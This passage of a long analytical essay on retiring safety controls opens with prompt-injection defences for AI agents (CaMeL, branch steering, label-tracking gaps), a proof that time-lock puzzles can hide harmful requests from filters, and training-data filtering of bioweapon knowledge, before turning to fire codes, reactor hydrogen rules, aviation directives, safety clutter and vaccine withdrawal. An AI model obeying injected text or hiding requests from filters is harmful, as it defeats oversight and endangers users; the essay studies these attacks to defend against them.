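Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to Priya. CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which never sees the minutes or any other outside text. The planning model writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that finds the minutes, looks up Priya's address in them and sends the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires reading outside text, such as finding the address in the minutes, the interpreter passes that text to a second model, which has no tools.

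Suppose someone has hidden a sentence in the minutes telling the assistant to delete the user's calendar. However it is worded, the sentence may completely deceive the second model, but that model cannot delete anything, and the program the interpreter follows has no deletion step. The system fixes the structure of the task before the untrusted data arrives, as a parameterised query does.

A subtler attack could make the second model return the attacker's address in place of Priya's. Separating the two models does not prevent this, since sending an email is part of the plan. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each use of a tool. If the policy allows the minutes to go only to people who attended the meeting, the interpreter refuses to send them to the attacker.

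This partly answers the NCSC's pessimism, because a defence exists against attacks that try to add an action to the user's task. The remaining question is what drawbacks it has. David C himself cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on this kind of design.

This kind of protection can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby and colleagues, reports rerunning CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for AI agents, combined with attacks. CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks correctly with its policies switched on, about half its level with them off. The figure should not be taken as CaMeL's score on agent tasks in general, because Garby and colleagues were promoting a rival system and banking is probably a hard case for CaMeL. Many of the banking tasks involve paying someone whose details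 are in an outside document. The rival system, Randori, completed about twice as many of the banking tasks and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. If others can reproduce that result, agents can already have this kind of protection and lose less of their ability to complete tasks.

Some attack paths stay open even when CaMeL works as intended. The second model can still write a false summary, and the user may act on it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes another path called branch steering. If a plan says to forward urgent messages to the manager and archive the rest, a stranger can word a message so that the second model classifies it as urgent. The stranger can't add an action to the plan but can choose which of the planned actions is taken.

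The existing software also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss cases where a variable's value depends indirectly on untrusted data. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "unpaid" and changes it to "paid" only if an invoice carries a stamp. If there is no stamp, the variable keeps its trusted label, although its value depends on what the sender put in the invoice. They also point out that when a plan fails and the planning model tries again, the new attempt starts with clean labels even though the model has received error messages from the failed one. CaMeL censors those messages, but without a formal guarantee that nothing harmful gets through.

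Longer tasks make branch steering a bigger concern because their plans have more branches, and each branch that depends on outside text gives an attacker another choice to influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a whole computer, where the planning model must prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

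For now, the protection is strongest for agents with narrow jobs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which shares some authors with CaMeL, concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends limiting what agents can do, so that any untrusted text they read cannot trigger harmful actions.

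### What the impossibility proofs establish

A claim that something is impossible in principle needs a proof. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved several impossibility results for filters, the programs that inspect text on its way into or out of a model. They consider a user who wants harmful help from a model and a filter that has to stop him without seeing the model's internal workings.

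Their main theorem concerns filters on incoming prompts. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, which is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a calculation that takes a long time to solve but that its maker can answer quickly. The version in the proof uses

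r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A small example has r = 2, n = 55 and t = 10. A solver squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11, so she can multiply 4 by 10 to get 40 and replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 40. That remainder is 24, and 2^24 mod 55 is also 16. The shortcut saves little here. But if t is a trillion and n is hundreds of digits long, the solver needs a trillion squarings, one after another, while the maker needs a few thousand multiplications.

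An attacker can make such a puzzle and use its answer as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like a string of random digits. Text generators normally use random digits to choose each word, so the attacker can substitute the encrypted digits to produce an innocent-looking message. A model built for the purpose can recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the message from an ordinary one.

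A further theorem covers filters on the model's answers, including filters more powerful than the model. Here Ball and colleagues construct the definition of harm together with the model, so that an answer counts as harmful because of something hidden in it that no efficient filter can extract. They have in mind hard-to-foresee harms, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

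Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. Their theorems show only that for some models no external filter is adequate, and they grant that the models in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a model that decodes hidden puzzles. The theorems also don't predict how many real attacks a given filter would stop. A filter that misses messages containing such puzzles could still catch nearly all the attacks that users actually send. The theorems also don't rule out making a system safer by limiting what it can do. If an assistant has no way to make payments, hidden text can't get it to make one.

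In defence of their broader reading, Ball and colleagues point out that contrived flaws have become real ones before. In 2016 thieves stole more than 60 million dollars from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the result seriously when a model comes from an untrusted supplier, who could build in such behaviour deliberately. The buyer cannot rely on a filter as proof of safety in that case. When a company controls a model's training, how well a filter works is still a question for testing.

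### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A filter on a model's inputs or outputs leaves the dangerous ability inside the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the ability from forming. They focused mainly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone can download such a model and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

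They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological weapons. Their software searched the training text for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the stricter version of the experiment, it deleted every such document, removing 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless, which reduced the loss to about 5 per cent of that stage's documents. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

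O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on the filtered text and others on the unfiltered text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They were then tested on questions about biology that is close to weapons research but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

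The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. Its protection quickly wore off when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, presumably because there was no hidden knowledge to recover.

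Filtering comes closer to eliminating the hazard than any method that trains a model to refuse, but the hazard remains. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped protect against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could often find the material without a model, which limits the extra harm.

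They also concede that 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone who can do that can probably run them for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time. The harmless set of documents and questions they used cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much protection this difficulty gives.

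The experiment does not show whether a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it retains. It also covers only knowledge, and filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on behaviours that depend more on precise facts, because a model needs far more facts to give correct laboratory advice than to be rude.

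Removing dual-use knowledge also takes it away from people with good reasons to want it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps the weights private could train a model without the knowledge, store the material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The vaccine researcher would still get her answer. The hazard would then be in the database, and the developer would have to control access to it for as long as it exists.

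## How safety codes have retired controls, and why they seldom do

People may still have to keep a safety control after engineers have eliminated the hazard, because a building code, licence or official order often requires it. The rule stays in force until the body that wrote it changes the text. Such bodies occasionally delete a rule, but more often they limit it to places where the hazard remains.

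### Nitrate film and the fireproof booth

Until about 1950 most cinema film had a base of cellulose nitrate, a plastic that contains enough oxygen to burn without air, so smothering a nitrate fire does not put it out. In International Projectionist's *Nitrate versus Acetate Film Safety* (1957), Allen Cobb of the film manufacturer Eastman Kodak explained that nitrate film releases somewhat less heat per pound than wood but burns about fifteen times as fast. The gases it gives off are poisonous and flammable, and in a closed room they can build up dangerous pressure.

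Projectors pulled nitrate film past a very hot lamp, so fire codes required them to be in a fireproof booth. The wall facing the audience had only small openings, called portholes, for the beam and for the projectionist to see the screen. New York City's old code limited the size of the portholes and required glass in them and shutters to close them in a fire. The booth kept flames and gas away from the audience while people left, though it could not put out burning nitrate.

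The projectionist also had to be able to escape. In Moving Image Archive News' *Nitrate Film to Light Up the Egyptian Again* (2016), Leo Enticknap, who managed film presentation at the Egyptian Theatre in Los Angeles, estimated that the fumes from about 100 feet of nitrate film, little more than a minute of screen time, are enough to kill someone. He explained that nitrate booths therefore have an exit straight to the open air, which a person can reach while holding their breath.

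By 1950 the major American and Canadian manufacturers had switched to "safety" film, usually made of cellulose acetate. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes model fire codes for the United States, demonstrated the difference by setting light to loose piles of four materials. Cobb reported the results:

| Material (1,000 feet, 35 mm wide) | Burning time | Height of flames |
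|---|---|---|
| Nitrate film | 38 seconds | about 12 feet |
| Heavy paper | 124 seconds | about 2 feet |
| Cotton fabric | 155 seconds | up to 2 feet |
| Acetate film | 218 seconds | up to 2 feet |

Some of the acetate was still unburnt at the end. Cobb reported only one burn of each material, and his employer sold safety film, but the difference between nitrate and the other materials is too large for either fact to matter much. The comparison with paper was the most useful part for people who write codes, because buildings are full of paper that nobody keeps behind fire shutters.

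New York City followed this reasoning in its 1968 building code. *Highlights of New Building Code for New York City* (Justin, 1969) reported that the code's writers considered safety film about as combustible as paper in the same form. They dropped the requirements for shutters and glass and the limits on porthole size, and required only one exit from the projection room. They kept the requirement for approved noncombustible materials and the rule on venting lamps that give off harmful gases, since changing the film did not reduce those gases.

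The city continued to ban nitrate film unless the fire department issued a special permit. The rest of the change depends on this ban, because a booth with open portholes is safe only if nobody brings nitrate film into it. In effect, the city took its main assumption in closing the hazard, that booths would contain no nitrate film, and made it a legal requirement.

All this came 18 years after the manufacturers had switched. The city had not substantially changed its code since 1938, and it dropped the booth rules only when it replaced the whole code. The new code also corrected another rule that was too broad. The old code had recognised only theatres with a traditional framed stage and had required a fire curtain, which kept open stages out of New York. The new code distinguishes halls that use scenery from those that do not, and allows longer distances to the exits where there is no scenery.

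Nitrate prints survived in archives, and some film-makers and audiences still want to see them projected. NFPA 40, the association's standard for storing and handling nitrate film, therefore still applies to anyone who shows them. The Egyptian, which opened in 1922, screened nitrate occasionally until the early 2000s. In 2007, a tougher version of NFPA 40 made its booth illegal. Enticknap complained that the new version regulated a projection booth with six reels like an archive vault with 600,000, and that it required something like a nuclear bunker.

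The 2016 version set less strict requirements for theatres than for archives. That July the Egyptian began refitting its booth with more fire-resistant walls and better ventilation, helped by $350,000 from the Hollywood Foreign Press Association. One cinema thus brought back the fireproof booth when the hazard returned there, and no one reimposed the requirement on the others.

The projectionists' skills were harder to bring back. Enticknap pointed out that in 1930 every projectionist knew how to prevent a nitrate fire and what to do if one started. By 2016 only a handful of archivists, collectors and specialist projectionists had handled nitrate film, and the Egyptian's staff had to review all their procedures before using it again.

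### Hydrogen in nuclear reactors

The fuel in most power reactors sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, which engineers call cladding. If the reactor loses its cooling water, the hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam and leaves hydrogen:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The hydrogen collects in the containment, the strong sealed structure around the reactor. If it burns or explodes there, it may break the containment and let radioactive material escape.

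In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to be able to handle the hydrogen produced if up to 5 per cent of the fuel cladding oxidised, according to its *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003). The figure seemed cautious, because the commission had calculated the hydrogen from a standard accident, in which the reactor loses coolant but emergency cooling limits the damage, and multiplied it by five. The next year, in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 45 per cent of the cladding oxidised. The margin allowed for a worse version of the standard accident, but not for an accident that destroyed much of the core.

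The commission then added stronger controls that varied by containment type. In 1981 it required an inert atmosphere in two small designs, Mark I and Mark II. Operators fill these with nitrogen so any hydrogen has too little oxygen to burn. In 1985 it required hydrogen control systems in two other vulnerable designs, Mark III and the ice condenser. Igniters in these plants burn the hydrogen in small amounts before a dangerous quantity can collect. The systems must handle the hydrogen from 75 per cent of the cladding around the active fuel.

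Many plants also had recombiners, devices that turn hydrogen and oxygen back into water. Engineers had sized them for the small, slow hydrogen release in the 1978 rule. Research in the 1980s and 1990s found that a release of that size could not break a containment early in an accident, and that the danger came from severe accidents that produced far more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* concluded that recombiners had "little to no effect" on the consequences of those accidents.

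The commission took four years to remove the requirement. In 1999 it exempted one plant, San Onofre in California, as part of a pilot programme. That year Bob Christie of Performance Technology petitioned for a change at every plant. The commission's staff completed a feasibility study in 2000 and proposed letting each plant evaluate its own case and opt out. They then analysed the containment types themselves and found that every plant would reach the same answer on recombiners, so they recommended deleting the requirement for all plants. They published draft wording for comment in November 2001, and the final rule took effect in October 2003.

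The commission made a separate decision about each piece of equipment. It dropped the recombiners and the venting systems that backed them up. It kept the inert atmospheres and the igniters, because without them a severe accident would seriously threaten the containments that rely on them. It also kept a requirement that the air in the containment stay well mixed, so that hydrogen can't gather in one compartment.

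The commission downgraded hydrogen and oxygen monitors from the top safety class, which requires duplicates, standby power and proof that the equipment can withstand an earthquake. The industry had complained about the cost. Christie wanted to end the requirement for monitors altogether, but the commission refused because operators and emergency planners need the readings to judge how an accident is developing.

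The commission described the hydrogen from the standard accident as "not risk-significant", a weaker claim than saying the hazard had been eliminated. In a Mark I or Mark II containment, radiation slowly splits water and releases oxygen, so the inert atmosphere may become flammable again after some days. A recombiner could prevent that, but the commission decided that operators would have time to find another remedy and that maintaining the recombiners cost more than this late protection was worth. It therefore accepted a small residual risk and relied partly on accident guidelines that the industry had adopted voluntarily.

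French regulators had looked at the same hazard and ordered more equipment, telling the state electricity company in June 2001 to fit recombiners in all its pressurised-water reactors by the end of 2007. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributed the difference to French assumptions about how much hydrogen an accident produces, whether stray sparks would burn it off early, and how well a containment must perform. The equipment also differed, since the French plan needed about 40 recombiners per plant, enough for a severe accident, whereas the American devices could handle only a minor one. Both regulators could therefore agree that the old American recombiners were of little use, but they disagreed about whether a large containment needs any hydrogen control beyond its own size and strength.

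### The review after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Hydrogen leaked out of its Mark I containments and exploded in the buildings around them. That October the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the commission to require systems that could handle all the hydrogen a severe accident might produce. It argued that the total could exceed the amount produced when all the cladding reacts with steam, because other metal in a reactor reacts with steam too.

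The Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed its own review in 2016 and rejected the petition in 2020, giving its reasons in *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020). For large containments, it cited simulations of a loss of power at the Surry plant in Virginia. The amount of hydrogen corresponded to between 35 and 83 per cent of the cladding, with a mean of 55 per cent, and burning hydrogen did not break the containment early in any of the simulations. In ice condenser plants, early failure was possible only if the igniters did not work.

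That finding pointed to a weakness in the igniters, which needed mains power even though a long power cut is one of the events most likely to damage the core. The commission's staff had identified this problem before the 2003 rule but set it aside as a separate issue. After Fukushima the commission ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and its guidance included backup power for the igniters. It also brought the voluntary accident guidelines into its plant inspection programme.

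For Mark III plants, the calculations showed hydrogen equivalent to about 90 per cent of the cladding by the time the reactor vessel failed, more than the 75 per cent that the rule requires plants to plan for. The commission left the requirement unchanged because it estimated that such accidents were rare enough to keep the risk well below its safety goals. This is a reasonable argument for accepting a risk, but it depends on estimates of how often accidents happen. An inert atmosphere gives stronger protection because hydrogen can't burn in it as long as the oxygen stays low, however the accident began.

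Nothing in the review suggests that the commission was wrong to drop the old recombiners, which were far too small for an accident like Fukushima. Recombiners have since returned in a more capable form. Reactors licensed after 2003 must either have an inert containment or be able to handle the hydrogen from all the cladding while keeping its concentration below 10 per cent. One of the new designs, the Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor, has both an inert containment and catalytic recombiners.

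### Inspections that end with a repair

When aviation regulators impose a control, they often specify what will end it. If they find a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, they issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to its owners. The directive may require mechanics to inspect a part at fixed intervals until the owner completes a "terminating action", usually installing a redesigned part or making a permanent repair.

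The US Federal Aviation Administration used this method for two small helicopters, the Robinson R22 and R44. The metal skin on some of their rotor blades could come away from the spar, the beam that runs along the blade, and cause the pilot to lose control. A directive in 2011 ordered inspections. Its successor, directive 2014-23-16, kept a visual check before the first flight of each day and a closer inspection at least every 100 flying hours or at each annual inspection, whichever came first. Robinson had by then developed new blades, and the directive gave owners five years to fit them as the terminating action.

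Suppose that a fault takes 300 flying hours to grow from barely visible to dangerous, so that a mechanic who inspects every 100 hours has three chances to find it. If each inspection misses one fault in ten, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it every time is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

With these invented figures, one fault in a thousand still goes undetected. The chance of missing a fault is higher if the same mechanic overlooks the same awkward spot each time. Continued inspection can't remove this risk, but a blade without the fault doesn't need these inspections.

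A helicopter is exempt from the inspections only while it has the new blades. If an owner refitted an old blade from a storeroom, the original danger would return, so a directive has to identify blades by part number. The new blade still needs ordinary maintenance and has a limited service life, because the redesign dealt with only one fault.

### Controls dropped while the hazard remained

Governments also drop a control because they have other controls or because it is too burdensome. In December 2001 a passenger on a flight from Paris to Miami tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes. From 2006 the US Transportation Security Administration made passengers take off their shoes at airport checkpoints. The Department of Homeland Security ended the general rule in July 2025, citing better screening technology and its other layers of security. Passengers still pass through scanners and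 identity checks, and officers can ask someone to remove their shoes. People can still hide explosives in a shoe, so the department chose to rely on other controls. Outsiders cannot easily judge that choice because the scanners' detection rates are secret.

Britain gave up a control on road vehicles for a different reason: the vehicles had changed. An act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards in front of every road locomotive, and limited the vehicle to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote these rules for heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and had already caused fatal accidents. By the 1890s inventors were building much lighter motor cars, and an act of 1896 freed vehicles under three tons from the flag rule and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

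The lighter cars were easier to control, but they could still kill people. Parliament stopped requiring a person to walk ahead of them because a car that must follow a pedestrian is almost useless. It had to find other controls later, and in 1934, when 7,343 people died on British roads, it introduced a compulsory driving test and a 30 mph limit in built-up areas.

### Why codes attach conditions

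The people who write a code can't inspect every building or know what the next owner will do with it. If they delete a rule and the hazard returns, somebody has to notice, argue for the rule again and get it through a committee or a legislature. A conditional rule, which applies only where the hazard is present, avoids that delay. A cinema that wants to show nitrate film must have a suitable booth, however long it has operated without one, and a reactor with a Mark I containment must have an inert atmosphere, even if nobody ever builds another. Some authorities have withdrawn a control but kept it available. Health agencies stopped using one type of polio vaccine in 2016 but held a stockpile.

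Conditions work best when an inspector can check them easily. A part number on a rotor blade or the type of a containment is hard to dispute. Nitrate and acetate film look much alike, so manufacturers printed the word "safety" along the edge of the newer acetate stock. A rule that applied only to film "likely to burn quickly" would be far harder to enforce, because projectionists and inspectors would disagree about what that meant.

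A condition can also be too broad or too narrow. The 2007 version of NFPA 40 required a booth with a few reels to take the same precautions as an archive, so the Egyptian stopped showing nitrate. The 1978 hydrogen rule made the more dangerous mistake of being too narrow, because it considered only accidents in which little of the cladding oxidised. Code writers therefore have to review their conditions, even if a conditional rule saves them from reviewing every building.

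### Why removal is rare

Most organisations find it much easier to add a safety rule than to remove one. If 500 employees each spend ten minutes a week on a safety form that does nothing, they lose about 4,300 hours a year between them, but no individual loses enough to campaign against the form. Their manager also risks more by abolishing the form than by keeping it. The manager will get little credit for the time saved, and if somebody is then injured, even in an unrelated way, investigators will ask why the manager removed a safety measure.

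Research on the construction industry supports parts of this account. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* reports that construction firms are reluctant to remove safety measures even though they worry that their systems have become bloated. In *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues cite earlier work that lists blame-shifting and defensive paperwork among the causes of useless safety activity. Organisations also apply different standards of proof to adding and removing safety activities. The safety researcher Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, said that none of the organisations his team studied demanded evidence before adding an activity. Myosh sells safety software, so its article is useful mainly as a record of his remark.

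People also forget why a control exists. A code usually states what to do and leaves out the hazard that prompted it. Years later, nobody can check whether the hazard has gone because nobody remembers what it was. The American regulator could sort its hydrogen equipment in 2003 because its records showed which accident each item was for. Staff at Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, had less information about why their safety procedures existed, and described them as "the way it has always been" (Oberg, 2017, *The Woolworths Project*).

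Often nobody has the job of reviewing old rules. Woolworths employees called their company's habit of introducing safety programmes without evaluating them "launch and leave". New York's booth rules lasted until the city replaced its entire code, and the recombiner rule changed after an outside petition and a wider programme to align nuclear regulation with estimates of risk. A terminating action avoids much of this difficulty because the directive records the fault and specifies what will end the inspections. A mechanic who stops inspecting after fitting the new blade is therefore following the order and has no reason to fear blame.

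### Safety clutter

In 2018 Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make the work itself safer. Clutter wastes time and makes people cynical, so they comply on paper and pay less attention to the controls that protect them.

Rae and colleagues described three ways clutter builds up. An organisation may duplicate a control, for example by making a worker record the same hazard on two forms. It may apply a rule too widely, for example by requiring office staff to follow a protocol for high-risk field work. Or it may specify a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic task. New York's old fire-curtain rule had the second fault, because it was written as if every theatre had the same kind of stage.

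Raheemy and colleagues tried to make the idea of clutter precise enough to use on a building site. They held three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and observed work at 11 construction sites. They distinguish "pure" clutter, which has little value however people carry it out, from "conditional" clutter, a useful activity that has become excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard to use. A firm can drop pure clutter, but it should usually repair conditional clutter. For example, a crane safety briefing is worth keeping for the crane crew even if it wastes the painters' time.

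They warn that firms may otherwise remove too much and weaken a control that protects people. They also concede that more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries. Their study categorized what practitioners said and did, but did not test the effect of removing anything.

### A trial in thirty supermarkets

Researchers at Griffith University in Australia did remove safety rules, in a trial at 30 Woolworths supermarkets in and around Brisbane. It ran for about a year from September 2015. Michelle Oberg, the lead researcher, divided the stores into three groups of ten:

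- Control stores kept all their existing procedures.
- "Local ownership" stores dropped every safety procedure that state or federal law did not require.
- "Ownership and engagement" stores dropped the same procedures, and their managers also attended three workshops on a different approach to safety.

The approach, which its supporters call Safety Differently, treats employees as a source of solutions and pays more attention to why work usually goes well. The main thing the stores could drop was the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of checklists, team activities and legal requirements. Of the 20 stores that had the choice, 19 stopped doing the pack's compliance paperwork.

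Oberg compared each group's injuries during the trial with those of the year before. In the stores that had workshops, injuries that caused lost working time fell significantly (p = 0.03), by an average of 0.86 standard deviations, which is a large effect. In the stores that only dropped the rules, she reported neither a significant fall nor a rise. Employees in both trial groups rated their managers higher on empowering staff. Some stores also fixed hazards that had remained despite the paperwork. One, for example, identified its badly made box cutters as a danger and tried different knives.

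Oberg concluded that the trial probably explained the fall in injuries, but accepted that she could not prove it. There is good reason to be more cautious than she was, because she did not report allocating stores at random and the groups came from different areas. Many workshop stores were in outlying places such as Jimboomba and Goodna, while several control stores were in established suburbs such as Sunnybank. A difference between districts could have affected injuries in one group but not another.

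Chance is another possible explanation. If Oberg ran a separate test on each of the three groups, and nothing had really changed in any of them, the probability that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.03 or lower is

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09

or about one in eleven. A significant fall in one group also doesn't establish that it did better than the others. That would need a direct comparison of the changes, which she does not report. The staff surveys began halfway through the trial, so they cannot show whether the groups differed before it started.

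Oberg argued that extra attention from researchers was an unlikely cause, because all 30 stores had the same surveys, emails and observations. But only ten had the workshops, which gave their managers a good deal of extra attention. She also considered whether those ten stores had stopped reporting some injuries and saw no sign of it, though she describes no independent check. Woolworths paid for her doctoral scholarship, and her main supervisor was Sidney Dekker, the best-known advocate of the approach being tested.

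There was also little wider evidence for the approach. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) found no peer-reviewed studies showing that Safety Differently or related schools of thought reduce injuries. Cooper is a safety consultant who defends the traditional approach and calls his article a position paper, so he is not neutral. His demand for evidence is still fair, and it applies equally to the checklists that Woolworths had never evaluated.

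A later project by the same Griffith laboratory studied crews renewing water pipes for Logan Water, a utility near Brisbane. According to the Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, the project found that documents and procedures had little to do with keeping the crews safe, and that removing clutter made them more productive. The crews did highly repetitive, routine work, in which safe habits can become part of the job. These findings may not apply to crews who face unfamiliar hazards.

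The supermarket trial is therefore weak evidence that removing rules reduces injuries, and somewhat better evidence that a shop can drop many checklists without an obvious increase in injuries. It could not detect a small increase in the risk of a rare disaster, because 20 stores would probably have no such disaster in one year with or without the rules. The stores also kept every control that the law required, including fire evacuation procedures. Oberg advised Woolworths to move the legal and administrative parts of the safety pack into the checks that store managers already carried out, and to keep the activities that got employees talking about hazards.

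## Withdrawing a control and watching for the hazard's return

Woolworths could have restored its checklists within days if injuries had risen, but a vaccine takes much longer to bring back. Once a country stops using one, children grow up without protection, manufacturers switch to other products, and the health workers who knew the disease retire. Health agencies have tried to withdraw two vaccines worldwide, those against smallpox and type 2 polio. The smallpox withdrawal succeeded, though it had a downside that became clear only decades later, and the polio withdrawal failed badly.

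### Planning a withdrawal

Planners should first list everything the control does, because it may protect people from more than the hazard it was introduced for. The guard on the carton factory's old machine, for example, may also have kept sleeves out of the drive belt, which is still there after the blade has gone. Planners then need to confirm that the hazard is gone from every place where the control operates, including those inspectors rarely visit.

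Planners need a way to restore the control in case they were wrong to remove it. That means usable stock, a supplier who can make more, and people who know how to use it. Removing the control in stages limits the harm from a mistake, and the first stage provides evidence for the next. At each stage, planners have to measure the hazard itself, because counting the sites that have complied only confirms that the control is gone.

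Those withdrawing a control should also define failure before they start, while nobody's reputation depends on the withdrawal succeeding. They can do this with a reinstatement trigger, which specifies a measurement, a level, a date and who must act. For example, a health ministry might commit to resuming vaccination in any province where a virus is still spreading six months after its discovery. A promise to "monitor the situation" is not a trigger, because it doesn't oblige anyone to act, whatever the monitoring finds.

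### Smallpox vaccination and mpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated.

Britain ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1971 and the United States in 1972, and the remaining countries stopped by the mid-1980s. The vaccine killed about one in a million first-time recipients. With some 130 million births a year worldwide, vaccinating every child would have caused roughly 130 deaths a year to prevent a disease that no longer existed.

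Health workers could confirm the end of smallpox more easily than that of most diseases. The virus infected only people, and nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, so health workers could trace each outbreak to its end. The vaccine contained a different live virus, vaccinia, which could not turn into smallpox.

The smallpox virus still exists. Laboratories in Atlanta and Siberia hold the official stocks, and in 2014 American government scientists found six forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington. Canadian researchers have since built a close relative, horsepox, from DNA they ordered by post, so destroying every vial would not rule out the virus's return. Governments therefore keep vaccine. WHO has held a few million doses in Switzerland, with pledges of about 30 million more, and the US government says it has enough for everyone in the country.

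The vaccine also protected people against monkeypox virus, which lives in wild animals in central and west Africa and causes mpox, a related but usually less deadly disease. Studies of households in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, found that this protection was about 85 per cent. WHO knew about this protection and supported an active search for mpox cases in Zaire from 1981 to 1986. Its experts concluded that the virus passed between people too rarely to justify more vaccination.

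They had to estimate how the virus would behave once immunity had faded. Suppose that each patient would infect R₀ other people in a population without immunity, that a share v of people have had the vaccine, and that it prevents a fraction e of infections. Each patient then infects, on average,

R = R₀ × (1 − v × e)

In an invented example, a disease has an R₀ of 1.2 and a vaccine gives 85 per cent protection. If 70 per cent of people have had the vaccine, R is about 0.5 and outbreaks soon die out. If the share falls to 10 per cent, R is about 1.1 and an outbreak can keep going by itself.

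Mpox did become more common. Anne Rimoin and colleagues reported in 2010 that its incidence in one Congolese health zone had risen twentyfold, from 0.72 cases per 10,000 people in the 1980s to 14.42 in 2006–07. People vaccinated against smallpox had about a fifth of the risk of unvaccinated people.

The direct loss of protection cannot account for the whole increase. Even if everyone had been vaccinated in the 1980s and nobody in 2006, a fivefold difference in individual risk would have multiplied cases by only five. The remaining factor of four may include extra spread among people who were no longer immune, which would also be a result of the withdrawal. Better counting, or more hunting of forest animals during years of war and poverty, may also have contributed. The fivefold figure is uncertain because the vaccinated people were all adults, and adults and children are exposed to the virus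 in different ways.

Lost immunity is only one explanation for the worldwide mpox outbreak that began in 2022, with more than 100,000 confirmed cases. The virus spread mainly through sexual contact between men, and genetic evidence suggests that it had already been passing from person to person in Nigeria for several years. Most patients were too young to have had the smallpox vaccine. But young adults in Europe and America had gone without it since the 1990s with no such outbreak, so lost immunity probably helped the virus spread but did not start the outbreak.

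Ending vaccination was still the right decision, because the old vaccine is especially dangerous to people with untreated HIV, which was spreading through central Africa in the same years. But the active search for mpox ended too soon, in 1986, and health agencies had only patchy figures on the disease for the next two decades. The stockpiles proved useful against mpox in 2022, when health services gave people at risk a newer and safer vaccine that governments had bought in case smallpox returned.

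### A vaccine that could cause the disease

Poliovirus has three types. Wild type 2 virus was last detected in 1999, in India, and an international commission certified its eradication in September 2015. The standard oral vaccine still contained weakened live viruses of all three types.

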